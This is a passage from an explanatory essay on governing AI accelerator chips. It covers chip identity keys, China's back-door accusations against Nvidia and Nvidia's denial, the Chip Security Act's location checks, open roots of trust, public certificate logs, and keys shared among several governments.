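Replacing the key that checks vouchers frees the owner from the manufacturer without changing the chip's identity. A chip under oversight should allow this, but it should not let the owner replace the identity, because that would break the chip's entry in the register. If a law did require manufacturers to approve transfers, it should set a short deadline, treat silence as consent and let buyers appeal.

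The manufacturer can also certify chips that don't exist, or revoke the certificates of genuine chips sold by a dealer it dislikes. Pritikin and colleagues warn that someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key might be able to do the same.

### China, Nvidia and back doors

A foreign government has to worry about both the manufacturer and the country whose laws the manufacturer obeys. In 2025, after the US allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door, PC Gamer reported. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the agency demanded documentation of the alleged back door. Transformer linked China's concerns to American proposals for tracking chips, and TRT World reported that the agency had asked Nvidia whether location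 checks could give the US access to secure systems.

China's concern is reasonable even if the H20 has no back door. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, so it could add a hidden function in a later update, and a US law could require it to. A data centre can decline updates, but known security flaws in its GPUs then stay unfixed.

Nvidia published its reply in early August 2025, as GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) records. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that its chips had any of the three and argued that they never should. He mainly argued that attackers could exploit any built-in control, and that it would become a single point of failure for hospitals, air-traffic radar and other systems that use GPUs. He gave the example of the Clipper Chip,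 an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for the authorities to recover its keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged users' trust. Reber distinguished built-in controls from optional software that customers install knowingly, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it doesn't require any of this. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a timed location check can use a software update and the attestation chips already have. The Clipper Chip needed special hardware and let the government read private messages, whereas a location check doesn't reveal the data or program on a chip and can't slow the chip down. The group also says that the act "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches.

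The technical part of that reply is sound. An identity key gives nobody the power to disable a chip, and Reber's argument about single points of failure applies to off-switches, not to signed replies. But the legal claim goes too far. Under the text that the supporters quote, the act may not be "construed as requiring" mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. This would stop the Commerce Department from using the act to demand a kill switch, but Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law. Foster's planned bill, which would require chips to verify a licence before operating, could be such a law.

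Reber's distinction between forced and optional controls has also become less clear. Nvidia has announced that some cloud companies outside the US must use Fleet Intelligence, so its location software is no longer optional for them. The Standard called Nvidia's new openness to government export limits a notable shift.

The commercial risk is that foreign buyers will choose untracked chips. Transformer reports an argument that tracking could make Huawei's chips more attractive, although they were still well behind. Nvidia has few sales left to lose in China, where its data-centre sales were close to zero by August 2026, according to The Standard. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there. The argument now matters more for countries that can still buy from both American and Chinese suppliers.

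A power to disable chips would meet much more resistance than a location check. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because this power would give whoever controlled it a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. Rival countries would therefore find it easier to reach an agreement that started with identity and location and excluded off-switches.

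### Open designs

A foreign government can read the circuit design and code of an open root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, instead of relying on the manufacturer's description. It can check, for example, that no command exports the identity key. This is partly why Petrie and Aarne suggested these two designs for their guarantee processor.

But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Schoen raised this problem in 2003 and noted that security hardware can leak secrets, even through attestation certificates, in ways its owner can't detect. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature. A dishonest chip could choose these numbers so that its signatures gradually revealed its private key to someone who knew the pattern. Inspectors would have to open randomly chosen chips and compare the circuits with the design, which destroys the chips and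 requires specialist equipment.

Openness also covers very little of an accelerator. Caliptra occupies a quarter of a square millimetre, which would be about 0.03% of a chip the size of the H100 (814 square millimetres), and a back door could be anywhere in the rest.

### Second certificates and public logs

Several authorities can certify the same identity key. A manufacturer and a treaty body could each sign a certificate for every chip at the factory, and verifiers could require both. The manufacturer could then no longer create a valid identity for a nonexistent chip by itself. If it revoked its certificate for a genuine chip, the treaty body's certificate would still be valid, and the disagreement would prompt an investigation. Neither party would need access to the other's signing key. However, the treaty body would need staff at the factory, because otherwise it would certify whatever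 keys the manufacturer sent it.

A public log would make secret certificates harder to use. Websites already have one in Certificate Transparency. Issuers add each certificate to a log that can only grow, and browsers can reject a certificate without proof that it was logged. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, which keeps the proofs short. For ten million chips, a proof needs about 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes.

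The log shows that a manufacturer issued a certificate, but not that the chip exists. Overseers would have to compare the log with factory records. If a factory made 1,000,000 working chips and the log had 1,000,200 certificates, someone would have to explain the extra 200. A public log would reveal how many chips a company makes, so manufacturers might insist that only overseers can read it.

Firmware versions could also be recorded in a public log. If verifiers rejected any version that wasn't in it, Nvidia couldn't secretly give one country's data centres a different version, because that version would either appear in the log or fail attestation. That would address part of China's concern. But the log would contain only hashes, so to check what a version does, outsiders would also need the source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same firmware from it. Nvidia keeps most of its GPU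 firmware secret.

### Roots held by several parties

Several parties can also share the signing key. In a "k-of-n" scheme, *n* parties each hold a share of the key, and any *k* of them can use it together. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2026) is a draft from the IRTF, a research body linked to the IETF. An earlier version lists k-of-n splitting as a way to preserve manufacturers' keys.

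Preserving a key is easier than sharing control of it, because if the parties must combine their shares of the key on one computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the whole key. Rival governments would need a scheme in which each party signs separately and the chip or the verifier counts the signatures.

They would also have to choose *k*, the number of signatures required. Suppose five governments share control of firmware signing, and each has a 95% chance of responding to an urgent fix within a day, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the chance that the fix is ready within a day is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If any three are enough, the chance is 99.9%, but three governments could then approve firmware that the other two regard as a threat.

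This makes sharing better suited to a root certificate, which the parties might use a few times a year, than to routine firmware. For off-switches, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed licences that all or most of a chosen group of governments would have to approve. Ansari rates a related idea, joint approval of large training runs, as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Its designers would still have to decide who holds the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what happens when one doesn't reply.
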